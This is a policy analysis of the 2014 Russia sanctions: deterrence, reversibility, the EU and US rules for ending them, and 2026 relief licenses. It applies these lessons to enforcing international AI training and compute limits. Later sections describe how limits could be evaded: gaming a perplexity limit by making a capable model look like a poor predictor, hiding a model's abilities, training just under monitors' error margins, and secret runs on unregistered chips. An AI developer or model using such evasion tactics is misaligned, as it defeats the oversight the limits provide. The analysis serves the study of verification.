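The best evidence for the officials' claim would be Russian records, such as a plan to take Mariupol and an order to cancel it because of sanctions. Without these, researchers can compare the timing of threats with troop movements. The claim would be stronger if Russia had repeatedly called off attacks soon after credible threats, even though its army was ready, and had gone ahead when Europe was divided. But there are only a few episodes from 2014 and 2015, and most have a plausible military explanation. Threats of sanctions may well have limited or delayed some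 Russian attacks, but the evidence that they prevented a march on Kyiv is very weak.

Two studies model what would have happened under different sanctions. *Counterfactual coercion* (Niemeier and Schneider, 2024) uses a statistical model trained on sanctions from 1989 to 2008 to predict later cases. Its results suggest that stricter EU sanctions after the annexation of Crimea could have changed Russian policy. *Can Sanctions Deter Wars?* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2026) uses an economic model of the choice between war and peace. It finds that the sanctions in force in 2024 could have deterred the 2022 invasion if the West had credibly announced them in 2021. Both studies support the view that the actual sanctions were too weak, but neither shows that they held Russia back.

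The second result also depends heavily on the word "credibly." According to Drezner, Western leaders threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, and Russian officials warned Putin a month beforehand that the costs would be high. Drezner thinks Putin invaded anyway because he cared more about controlling Ukraine than about the economic costs, believed Russia had protected its economy, and doubted Europe would stay united. If the first reason was decisive, even a fully credible threat might have failed.

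Shagina puts more of the blame on the sanctions imposed since 2014. Like Fishman, she argues that their mildness may have encouraged Moscow to take more risks. Yet she also credits the 2014 sanctions with helping to freeze the front line that September. The sanctions could have had both effects, since a measure can discourage an attack this month and still lead the target to conclude that the penalty for a larger one later would be tolerable.

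The invasion shows that any deterrent effect did not last, but even a temporary effect had some value. Secrieru argues that the sanctions gave Ukraine time to elect new leaders and rebuild its army and security services. Russia used the same years to reduce its debts and build up reserves, so it is hard to say which side gained more from the delay.

The sanctions' designers did not expect them to work alone. Singh told the Senate in 2018 that "sanctions aren't enough to change behavior," and told the House in 2019 that they are rarely enough by themselves, especially against an entrenched autocrat. He thought Putin's calculations had changed once the economic pain passed a certain level, but that the West had failed to persuade ordinary Russians that its purpose was honorable or even lawful. Besides new sanctions, Singh recommended exposing corruption in Putin's government and giving Ukraine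 economic aid on the condition that Ukraine strengthened the rule of law.

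## Reversibility and the conditions for lifting sanctions

Sanctions give a government a reason to change its conduct only if it expects them to be lifted once it has changed. The debt ban has lasted more than twelve years, even though it looked easy to end. OFAC had not seized anything it would later have to return, and it could let American banks lend to Sberbank again by publishing a page or two of text.

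Reversibility has a legal, a political and an economic side. Legal reversibility depends on who can revoke a measure and what procedure they must follow. Political reversibility depends on whether those people will revoke it once the target complies. Economic reversibility depends on how much the damage fades after the measure ends.

### How the American and European sanctions end

OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022) describes how the office tightened Directive 1 by issuing a new version. Until August 2017, OFAC could also have loosened the rules on its own, without a vote in Congress, by lengthening the permitted tenor, taking a company off the SSI list or withdrawing a directive. If OFAC did nothing, the sanctions stayed in force as long as the president renewed the underlying national emergency each year.

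The EU's sanctions expire unless member states renew them. The first ones ran for a year from 31 July 2014, and EU governments then renewed them for six months at a time. Each renewal needed every member state's agreement, so a single government could have let the sanctions lapse by withholding its vote. Viktor Orban, Hungary's prime minister until recently, repeatedly threatened to delay or block renewals to win concessions from the others, according to Pakhnyuk (2026), in *EU leaders agree to 12-month extension of Russia sanctions*. No government has carried out such a threat. In June 2026 the EU renewed the sanctions for a full year for the first time, to 31 July 2027, which gives governments half as many chances to threaten a veto.

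An expiry date makes partial relief awkward, even though it seems to favor the target. The EU needs unanimity to amend its sanctions before they expire as well as to renew them, so between renewals a government that wants to keep up the pressure can block any easing. At renewal, a government that wants relief has the advantage, because all the sanctions end at once if the members can't agree.

### The March 2015 condition

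In early 2015, the EU had to decide what Russia must do for the sanctions to be lifted. Its members disagreed about whether to renew the sanctions early or wait until July to see whether the new ceasefire held. The Moscow Times reported that Donald Tusk, who chaired the European Council of EU leaders, worked out a compromise with Angela Merkel and François Hollande. In its conclusions of 20 March, the Council linked the duration of the sanctions to "the complete implementation of the Minsk agreements" and noted that the parties were not due to finish until 31 December (European Council, 2015).

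Rettman (2015) reported this in EUobserver as a decision to keep the sanctions until the end of the year. Legally it was only a statement of intent, and governments took the binding decision in June. The condition did not cover Crimea, since the Minsk agreements did not deal with it and the leaders addressed the annexation in a separate paragraph. Russia could in principle have kept Crimea and still had the debt ban lifted. The American order was less clear on this point because it cited the annexation as one of its grounds, but Washington also used Minsk as its benchmark, according to the Atlantic Council's *The New Russia Sanctions Law* (2017).

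The EU had imposed the sanctions in steps but offered to lift them all at once. This is a problem if the target finds some of the terms much harder to accept than others. Suppose that full relief is worth $13 billion to Russia and requires 13 measures. Twelve cost Russia $0.5 billion each, and the last, giving up control of the border, costs either $5 billion or $10 billion. The EU can offer either all the relief at the end, or $1 billion of relief for each measure, or $0.6 billion for each of the easy ones and $5.8 billion for the border.

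| How the EU offers relief | Measures carried out if the border costs $5 billion | Measures carried out if the border costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 13 | 0 |
| $1 billion for each measure | 12 | 12 |
| $0.6 billion for each easy measure, $5.8 billion for the border | 13 | 12 |

If the border costs Russia $10 billion, full compliance costs it $16 billion, and it rejects an all-or-nothing offer. If the border costs $5 billion, full compliance costs $11 billion, and Russia accepts the same offer. Relief in equal steps gets 12 measures in both cases, because Russia takes the relief for the easy ones and never gives up the border. The best argument for the EU's condition is that relief in equal steps might have used up the EU's leverage on the measures that mattered least. The last scheme in the table does at least as well as the others in both cases, but the EU would have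 to know roughly what each measure costs Russia, and 28 governments would have to agree on how much relief to give for each.

Russia could also reverse some of its concessions. For example, it could withdraw its heavy weapons, get sanctions relief, and return the weapons a month later, when the EU would need unanimity to restore the sanctions it had lifted. A single test at the end at least avoided this problem. Divided governments could also agree on it more easily, and it kept those eager to resume trade from treating every quiet week at the front as progress.

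The condition's greatest weakness was that Russia could not meet it alone. Minsk II also required Ukraine to change its constitution and hold elections in the separatist areas. If Russia had done everything in its power but Ukraine's parliament had voted the changes down, the parties would still not have completely implemented the agreements. A condition limited to Russia's own obligations would have been fairer and would have given Moscow one less excuse. But the two sides disagreed about who had to act first, so someone would still have had to decide when Russia had done its part.

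The year-end deadline passed without full implementation, and the EU kept renewing the sanctions. Since the full-scale invasion, it has not tied them to any particular agreement. *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), states that the measures will stay for as long as Russia continues its illegal actions and violates basic rules of international law. This describes the offense but does not list the steps Russia could take to have the sanctions eased.

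### How Congress made relief harder

In 2017 Congress took away much of OFAC's freedom to ease the sanctions. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), which became law on 2 August, wrote six of Obama's executive orders into statute, including the one that authorized the sectoral sanctions. It also required the shorter tenors that took effect that November.

Section 216 of *115th Congress Public Law 44* requires the US president to report to Congress before ending these sanctions, waiving them for a particular company, or issuing a license that "significantly alters" American policy toward Russia. Congress then has 30 days to review the plan, or 60 if the report arrives between 10 July and 7 September. The president may not act during the review unless Congress votes to approve the plan. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, the president must wait another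 12 days, and 10 more after vetoing it. Relief that Congress opposed on the last day of a 30-day review could therefore be delayed until about day 52. Congress could then block it permanently only by overriding the veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

A president with the support of just over a third of either house can thus still lift the sanctions, if the relief meets the statute's other tests. Those tests may be the bigger obstacle. Under section 222, the president may end the sanctions on a person if that person has stopped the activity that led to them, or has taken "significant verifiable steps" toward stopping, and gives reliable assurances for the future. This condition makes sense for an official who organized a referendum in Crimea, but makes little sense for Rosneft, which OFAC listed because it operates in Russia's energy sector. Read literally, the test would require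 Rosneft to leave that sector. A president could argue that the relevant activity was Russia's war, but the statute refers to "activity conducted by the person."

OFAC can also shorten the new tenors but not lengthen them. CAATSA requires Directive 1, "or any successor directive," to ban new debt of more than 14 days, so OFAC could cut the limit to seven days but could not return it to 30 without violating the statute. The tenor was the easiest part of the ban to adjust in small amounts, so this restriction made it harder to reward small improvements.

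Congress acted because it feared that the Trump administration might lift sanctions as a "unilateral gesture to Russia," in the Atlantic Council's words. The statute can discourage a target from waiting in the expectation that the next president will drop the sanctions. But it can also lead the target to expect sanctions whatever it does, which would leave it no reason to comply. The net effect depends on how much the law changes each expectation.

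Suppose the sanctions cost Russia $10 billion a year. Before the law, Moscow sees a 50 percent chance that they will continue if it defies the West and a 10 percent chance if it complies, so compliance saves it an expected $4 billion a year. If the law raises these chances to 90 and 30 percent, the saving grows to $6 billion and Moscow has more reason to comply. If the law raises them to 90 and 60 percent, the saving falls to $3 billion. A statute could make sanctions more likely to continue under defiance, without making them much more likely to continue after compliance, by stating exactly which acts would bring relief and requiring the president to grant it once they had taken place. CAATSA permits relief but never requires it.

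The statute's findings also combine grievances over Ukraine with others over Russia's cyberattacks and its interference in the 2016 American election. If Moscow had carried out the Minsk agreements in 2018, members of Congress still angry about the election could have voted against relief, and Russia would have had good reason to expect that.

In 2017, Russia was far from complying, so a stronger promise of relief would probably have changed little, and there was a real risk that Washington would give up the sanctions for nothing. CAATSA was probably a reasonable tradeoff at the time. It would have caused problems later, in a serious negotiation, when American diplomats needed to offer something they could deliver.

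### If Russia had carried out half of Minsk

Suppose by spring 2016 Russia had pulled back its heavy weapons, withdrawn its fighters, exchanged its prisoners and given monitors free access, but still controlled the border and refused to allow elections under Ukrainian law. The sanctioning governments would have wanted to reward these steps without giving up the rest of their leverage.

The EU's own condition did not require it to give Russia any relief. But that condition was a political commitment, and EU leaders could have changed it, most naturally at the summer renewal. They could have renewed the sanctions on oil companies and dropped those on banks, or allowed banks to borrow for up to a year. Poland or Lithuania might have objected, but if either had blocked the compromise, Hungary or Italy could have refused a full renewal, and all the sanctions would have lapsed. That threat would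 have pushed the hawkish governments toward a deal. If Russia had instead finished its half of the measures in September, after the renewal, the hawkish governments could have blocked any easing until the next one.

The United States could have acted much faster in 2016, since OFAC could have issued a new Directive 1 the same afternoon. Raising the limit on loan maturities from 30 days back to 90 would have been largely symbolic, but a one-year limit would have had some value. A bank would have needed five consecutive loans to cover five years instead of about 60, and Washington could still have cut off its funding within a year if the fighting resumed.

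Two years later most of these options were gone.

| Reward for partial compliance | EU | United States before August 2017 | United States after August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer loans for banks | All members agree | OFAC amends the directive | Probably a new law, for anything above 14 days |
| Taking one company off the list | All members agree | OFAC decides | A test of the company's own conduct, then review by Congress |
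| Ending all the debt limits | One member refuses to renew | OFAC withdraws the directives | The same test for each company, then review by Congress |

CAATSA allowed for partial compliance, but only for companies that were not yet under sanctions. The president could waive the first application of the Ukraine-related sanctions to a person by certifying that Russia was "taking steps" to implement Minsk and that the waiver served vital national security interests or helped to enforce the law. Implementing half of the Minsk measures would surely have counted as taking steps. Washington could therefore have rewarded Russia by holding back new sanctions, but it would have struggled to lift existing ones.

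The EU and US sanctions could also end at different times. In 2018 a single EU government could have ended the EU's debt ban by refusing to renew it, while the American ban continued. Most European banks need dollars and fear OFAC, so many would probably still have avoided Sberbank, and Russia would have received less relief than the EU had offered.

### Whether any company left the list because Russia complied

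Russia never met the Minsk condition, so no major company could leave the SSI list as a reward for meeting it. Companies can also come off the list for ordinary reasons, such as a merger or sale, and OFAC records the date of every removal in yearly files. None of the 11 companies that OFAC put under the debt directives in 2014 is known to have come off because of anything Russia did in Ukraine.

The best-known relief for a large Russian company involved a full block. In April 2018 OFAC blocked the aluminum producer Rusal because the businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Aluminum prices jumped, and OFAC issued a series of licenses to let customers keep buying. OFAC lifted the block in January 2019, after Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent company to below half. The House of Representatives voted by a large majority to disapprove of lifting it, but the resolution fell three votes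 short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

Rusal got relief because its owner did something that the company could arrange and OFAC could check, even though Russia's conduct in Ukraine had not improved. The same kind of bargain would not have worked for Rosneft or Sberbank, because the state controlled them and they were sanctioned for belonging to an important sector. Sanctions on such companies can give the government a reason to act, but the companies themselves can only lobby it.

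### Whether the effects would have faded

If OFAC had withdrawn the debt directives in 2016, American banks could have made five-year loans to VTB immediately. Some of the damage would probably have faded quickly. Many of the lenders that had avoided unlisted Russian companies were already returning by mid-2015, even with the sanctions in force, and the listed companies would have regained part of their old market.

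Other losses would have outlasted the sanctions. Exxon had left the Kara Sea and would not have rebuilt a $700 million drilling program when the next Congress might reimpose sanctions. Yamal LNG already had Chinese loans. Banks that had given up on Russian customers as too much trouble would have needed a reason to retrain their staff. Relief also loses value as a target adapts, and by 2019 permission to borrow in New York was worth less to Russian banks than it would have been in 2015.

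Governments can restore the debt ban, unlike blocking, without trapping lenders who came back while it was lifted. If OFAC had taken VTB off the list in 2016 and put it back in 2018, an American fund that had bought a VTB bond in between could have kept it and collected the interest. Investors are more likely to use a period of relief if they know they can keep their existing loans when it ends, so the exemption for old debt makes relief more valuable. It also lets a target borrow heavily while relief lasts, as Russian banks did after the warning of March 2014.

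### Relief as a bargaining tool and as a fuel policy

The second Trump administration presented possible sanctions relief as a way to win concessions from Russia when it tried to negotiate an end to the war, according to Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's 'jackpot for Putin' move on Russian oil sanctions means*. It also increased the pressure in October 2025, when the Treasury blocked Rosneft and Lukoil and called for an immediate ceasefire. OFAC issued four licenses with the new sanctions, and three of the licenses were to expire within a month, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

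The sanctions relief Russia received in 2026 came after the war with Iran disrupted energy supplies, and had little to do with the peace talks. On 12 March, OFAC issued a one-month license for sales of sanctioned Russian oil already loaded onto ships, as FDD's *Russia Sanctions Relief Offers Moscow a Windfall, Little Relief to Energy Markets* (2026) describes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would not renew the license, which expired on 11 April, but on 17 April OFAC issued another, valid until 16 May. Kyiv Independent's *Trump letting Putin 'play him for a fool,' US lawmakers say* reports that Senate Democrats called the renewal "shameful."

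Critics objected that Washington was giving up leverage for nothing. Defense One (2026) quoted Mike Pompeo, a secretary of state in Trump's first term, who had written that sanctions are "hard to put back on once taken off." A license with an end date legally solves that problem, since the sanctions return unless OFAC acts, but the pressure that led to the first license remained when it expired. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the waivers had left world oil prices higher than before. That is hard to establish because the war was also raising prices, but the waivers clearly did not solve the shortage.

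Congress again made permanent relief harder. The Senate passed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act by 86 votes to 11 on 7 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and Trump signed it in September. The act lets presidents impose tariffs of up to 100 percent on major importers of Russian energy (Ruthven, *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law*, 2026). The administration had supported it (Office of Management and Budget, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 2026).

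Before the vote on the US Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backed it, said the bill would write the existing executive orders into law so that no president could quietly revoke them. The version introduced in July did this for the sanctions issued under a national emergency separate from the one declared in 2014, since CAATSA had already written the 2014 orders into law. According to FDD Action, the sanctions would end only if Russia signed and upheld a peace agreement that Ukraine accepted, and Congress would have time to review the decision. A waiver would need a written certification that it served the national interest.

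This condition is better than the Minsk one because everybody can see whether Russia has signed a treaty. But it is still all-or-nothing, and it again depends partly on Ukraine's consent. "Upheld" also has no obvious end date, so Russia could sign, withdraw and behave well for a year without knowing whether it had done enough.

A few weeks after signing the act, on 9 October, Trump announced an agreement with Putin under which Russia would supply diesel to the United States and the world market. The same day OFAC issued *General License No. 135* (2026), which allows Americans to buy, ship and import Russian diesel until 7 April 2027. It does not let American banks debit accounts of Russia's central bank, finance ministry or National Wealth Fund. The license covers the regulations that contain the 2014 directives as well as the later ones, so on its face it also lifts the old debt limits for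 any dealing related to a diesel sale.

Anderson (2026), in *Dissecting Trump's Deal for Russian Diesel*, describes the announcement as a political response to high fuel prices before the midterm elections. A Steptoe note in Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that American diesel prices were near a record and that a bipartisan group of senators urged Trump to cancel the deal, arguing that it would violate an April 2022 law against importing Russian oil. The license took effect without CAATSA's 30-day wait, so the administration presumably did not think that it significantly altered policy toward Russia. That judgment seems doubtful, since the license allowed imports of a fuel that the United States had sanctioned for years.

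CAATSA sensibly exempts routine licenses from review. The Atlantic Council welcomed the exemption because OFAC uses such licenses to limit harm to Americans and their allies and to fix mistakes. Without them, a government might be afraid to impose a broad sanction. But these licenses, combined with strict rules for permanent relief, have given Russia perverse incentives. Moscow can win lasting relief by changing its conduct only if it reaches a settlement that Ukraine accepts and Congress does not block, while it needed only a fuel shortage in the United States and a telephone call to win six months of relief for an important export.

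Russia may also have contributed to the shortage. It had banned diesel exports on 8 July, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call* (2026), so part of what Putin offered in October was fuel Russia had been keeping off the market. Russia may have had domestic reasons for the ban, and there is no sign that it planned the exchange. The EU and Britain kept their own bans on Russian diesel, so tankers carrying it under the American license still cannot unload in Rotterdam.

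## What partial violation of an AI compute or training limit would be

Other governments could see Russia take Crimea, and the sanctions that followed applied to companies whose debts were largely public. A country would break an international limit on AI inside data centers, and other governments might learn of it only from electricity use or a whistleblower. Whether they would consider the violation small depends on what the limit caps and how well they can measure it.

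As of December 2026, no international limit on AI computing power or training is in force. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither government's announcement of the agreement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions a cap. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it does not forbid such models.

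Britain wants agreement on common AI safeguards during its 2027 G20 presidency (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Its proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies have signed ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*), but these company pledges do not bind any state.

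### What a limit would cap

Researchers measure the size of an AI training run by the number of simple calculations, or operations, it takes, and a training limit can cap that number. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as part of a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The cap is strict enough to ban a new run as large as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

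A compute limit caps how many chips someone can hold without monitoring. The same draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The cap would make a secret training run above the banned size impractical, but someone could still carry out a smaller one without the required approval.

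The number of operations is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). A cap at that level would have allowed most of them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the cap as algorithms improve. The parties could instead cap capability directly, but they would have to agree on a test.

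### Kinds of violation

A party could break these limits in several ways, and the mildest are not always the easiest to detect or undo.

| Violation | Can others see it? | Can they measure it? | Can the party correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small overshoot in a declared run | Yes, if they monitor the site | Roughly | Easily during the run, but not afterwards |
| Late declaration | Yes, once the deadline passes | Exactly, in days | Yes, unless the run is already over |
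| False declaration | Only if other evidence contradicts it | As well as the other evidence allows | The record, but not the lost trust |
| Refused inspection | Immediately | No, because they don't know what it hides | Yes, if inspectors get in before evidence disappears |
| Unregistered chips | Only after a search or a tip | By counting them, once found | Yes, but not what the chips have already computed |
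| Secret large run | Perhaps, from power use, chip purchases or informants | Roughly, from the number of chips and the time | Hardly at all |

A small overshoot can be an honest mistake. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ operations and a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ to train a model on text, then 0.3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a second stage that rewards the model for good answers. The developer is 20 percent over the cap if the agreement counts both stages, but within it if only the first counts. The parties would also have to decide whether to count training runs that failed and were restarted.

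If monitors notice the overshoot in time, the developer can stop the run before the model is finished. Once the model is finished, the developer can only promise to delete it. A copy of a model with a trillion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, considers whether countries could give up dangerous AI systems and return to weaker ones, and notes that verifying this would be difficult.

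A late declaration can be a serious violation. If a training run takes three months and the declaration is three months late, monitors have missed the whole run. A refused inspection is the easiest violation to establish but the least informative, because the country may be hiding a banned run or protecting military or commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, so the second explanation would often be believable. While diplomats argued about the refusal, the site's operators could erase their records in minutes, although moving thousands of chips would be much harder.

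Unregistered chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies look for them by tracking the supply chain, monitoring power consumption, carrying out challenge inspections at suspected sites and encouraging whistleblowers. Once inspectors find the chips, they can move them to a monitored site and calculate the most computation the chips could have done. A thousand H100s at half speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days, and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ in a year. If a country has hidden a thousand of these chips for a year, the other parties have to consider that it may already have finished a banned run.

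There are more methods for checking a known data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts them into mechanisms on the chips, mechanisms elsewhere in the building, and methods that rely on personnel. For example, sensors could help estimate how much computing has been done, and inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. Most of these methods require access to the site, so they would do little to reveal a secret run somewhere else. To find one, governments would depend more on intelligence and on people willing to report it.

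### A cap of 10²⁵ operations and an error of 30 percent

Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 10²⁵ operations, and monitors can estimate a run's size to within 30 percent. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the length of the run. Any of these figures could be wrong.

| Estimate | Range for the true size | Conclusion |
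|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.49 to 0.91 × 10²⁵ | Within the cap |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵ | Ambiguous |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 to 1.95 × 10²⁵ | Over the cap |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ | Far over the cap |

If every size in the range is equally likely, an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ means about a 78 percent chance of a violation. That is enough to ask for the developer's records, but a government that had to justify a penalty to its allies would want more certainty. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ leaves no such doubt, since even the bottom of its range is more than twice the cap.

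Monitors can be certain of a violation only when their estimate is above about 1.43 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that knew this might use 1.3 × 10²⁵ and hope that the estimate came out below 1.43 × 10²⁵. To be able to prove that every run above 10²⁵ is a violation, governments would have to set the legal cap at about 0.54 × 10²⁵. Any run truly larger than 10²⁵ would then produce an estimate of at least 0.77 × 10²⁵, and even the bottom of that estimate's error range would be at or above the cap. But developers would lose nearly half of the computation that the governments consider safe. More accurate monitoring would reduce this loss.

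How much a developer gains by exceeding the cap depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach the same capability. A developer that exceeds the cap by 20 percent then gets a capability it could have reached legally about two months later, while using three times the cap puts it a year ahead. A single 20 percent overshoot might matter little, but it would matter if the developer did it on every run.

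### The dispute over perplexity

Counting operations does not capture improvements in algorithms. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes measuring a model's perplexity instead (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, and measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

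Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

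Pachocki's published figures show how quickly a small overshoot could become a large one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model would have taken about eleven months to cross the range from 0.7 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. A developer that reported its results two months late could have passed through the whole range by then.

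Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it is easy to game and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed OpenAI to build o3.

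A developer games a perplexity limit by making a strong model look like a poor predictor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. An auditor would quickly notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to bring out hidden abilities with some extra training. Even so, it may be unclear whether a developer that changes its training objective is cheating or just trying a better method.

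Honest developers can also get figures that are not comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 84. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the other divides it into 150, its loss is 0.56 per token, and it alone would seem to break a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

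The gap left by reinforcement learning is harder to close. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. A company that later broke the limit could use all of these methods at once and catch up quickly, so its first overshoot might be a poor predictor of the next. They still favor the limit, because it would gain time and developers could add other measures to it. That seems right for a first voluntary standard, but the limit would be much weaker as the test for imposing penalties on a country, because the suspected party would control both the model and how it was trained.

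### What the proposals would do about a violation

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets different rules for training runs of different sizes. For enforcement, its overview lists export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, "standard international pressure" such as sanctions and visa bans, and action to disrupt the development of superintelligence if needed. These measures range from mild to severe, but the overview does not match them to particular violations. An unapproved run of 10²³ operations and a secret run of 10²⁶ would both break the agreement, and the coalition would have to decide how differently to treat them.

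*Keep the Future Human* relies more on national law. The agency and the member states would agree on limits, which would then have legal force in each state, and chips would report their use directly to the agency. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on advanced hardware. This system would work better against a company that exceeded the cap than against a government that chose to help it.

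*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that, even without an agreement, great powers will disable a rival's threatening AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage, and that this should deter everyone from starting one. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Its escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers. The steps become more violent, but every step after espionage is meant to stop the project, so the ladder provides little guidance for responding to a late declaration or a 20 percent overshoot of a limit.

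The developers' proposals are mostly about when to slow down. Altman and Pachocki earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Under Pachocki's common limits, developers would stop at each limit until they reached the milestone. Larsen and colleagues note that he does not say who would judge whether a developer had crossed a limit. Without a judge, nobody could decide on a penalty.

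In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He proposes American legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. They would be well placed to notice a small overshoot in time to stop the training run. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on the country. Export controls are one of the penalties in Scher and colleagues' draft, so the United States would already be using that penalty before China had broken any limit.

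None of this is a schedule of penalties for partial noncompliance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still treated the matter as unsolved in 2025. Its questions for researchers include what steps governments could add to an escalation ladder, how they could keep retaliation narrow and explain it clearly to the other side, and what de-escalation would look like.

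## Whether the 2014 design would work for AI limits

A coalition that wanted a schedule of penalties for AI violations could borrow from the 2014 sanctions in two ways. It could copy them directly, by barring its investors from buying new shares in the offending developer or making it long-term loans. Or it could instead withhold new computing supplies, such as chips, repairs and cloud contracts (rented time in someone else's data center), while letting the developer keep what it already has.

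### A ban on new money for one company

OFAC put Russian companies on the SSI list for belonging to important sectors, not for their own conduct. Harrell suggested in 2015 that a similar debt ban could punish a single company for what it had done. His example was a large foreign company that had profited from stolen American trade secrets, when freezing its assets would cause too much economic or diplomatic trouble. An AI developer that had exceeded a training limit or a company building an unregistered data center would be a similar target.

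A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. A debt ban could therefore stop a company that was still building its data center, but a company with a finished one might well cover the running costs out of revenue.

The ban would also affect some developers much more than others. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The Chinese technology group Alibaba needs investors less. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that it spent $7.6 billion on capital projects in the same quarter and still had a strong cash buffer.

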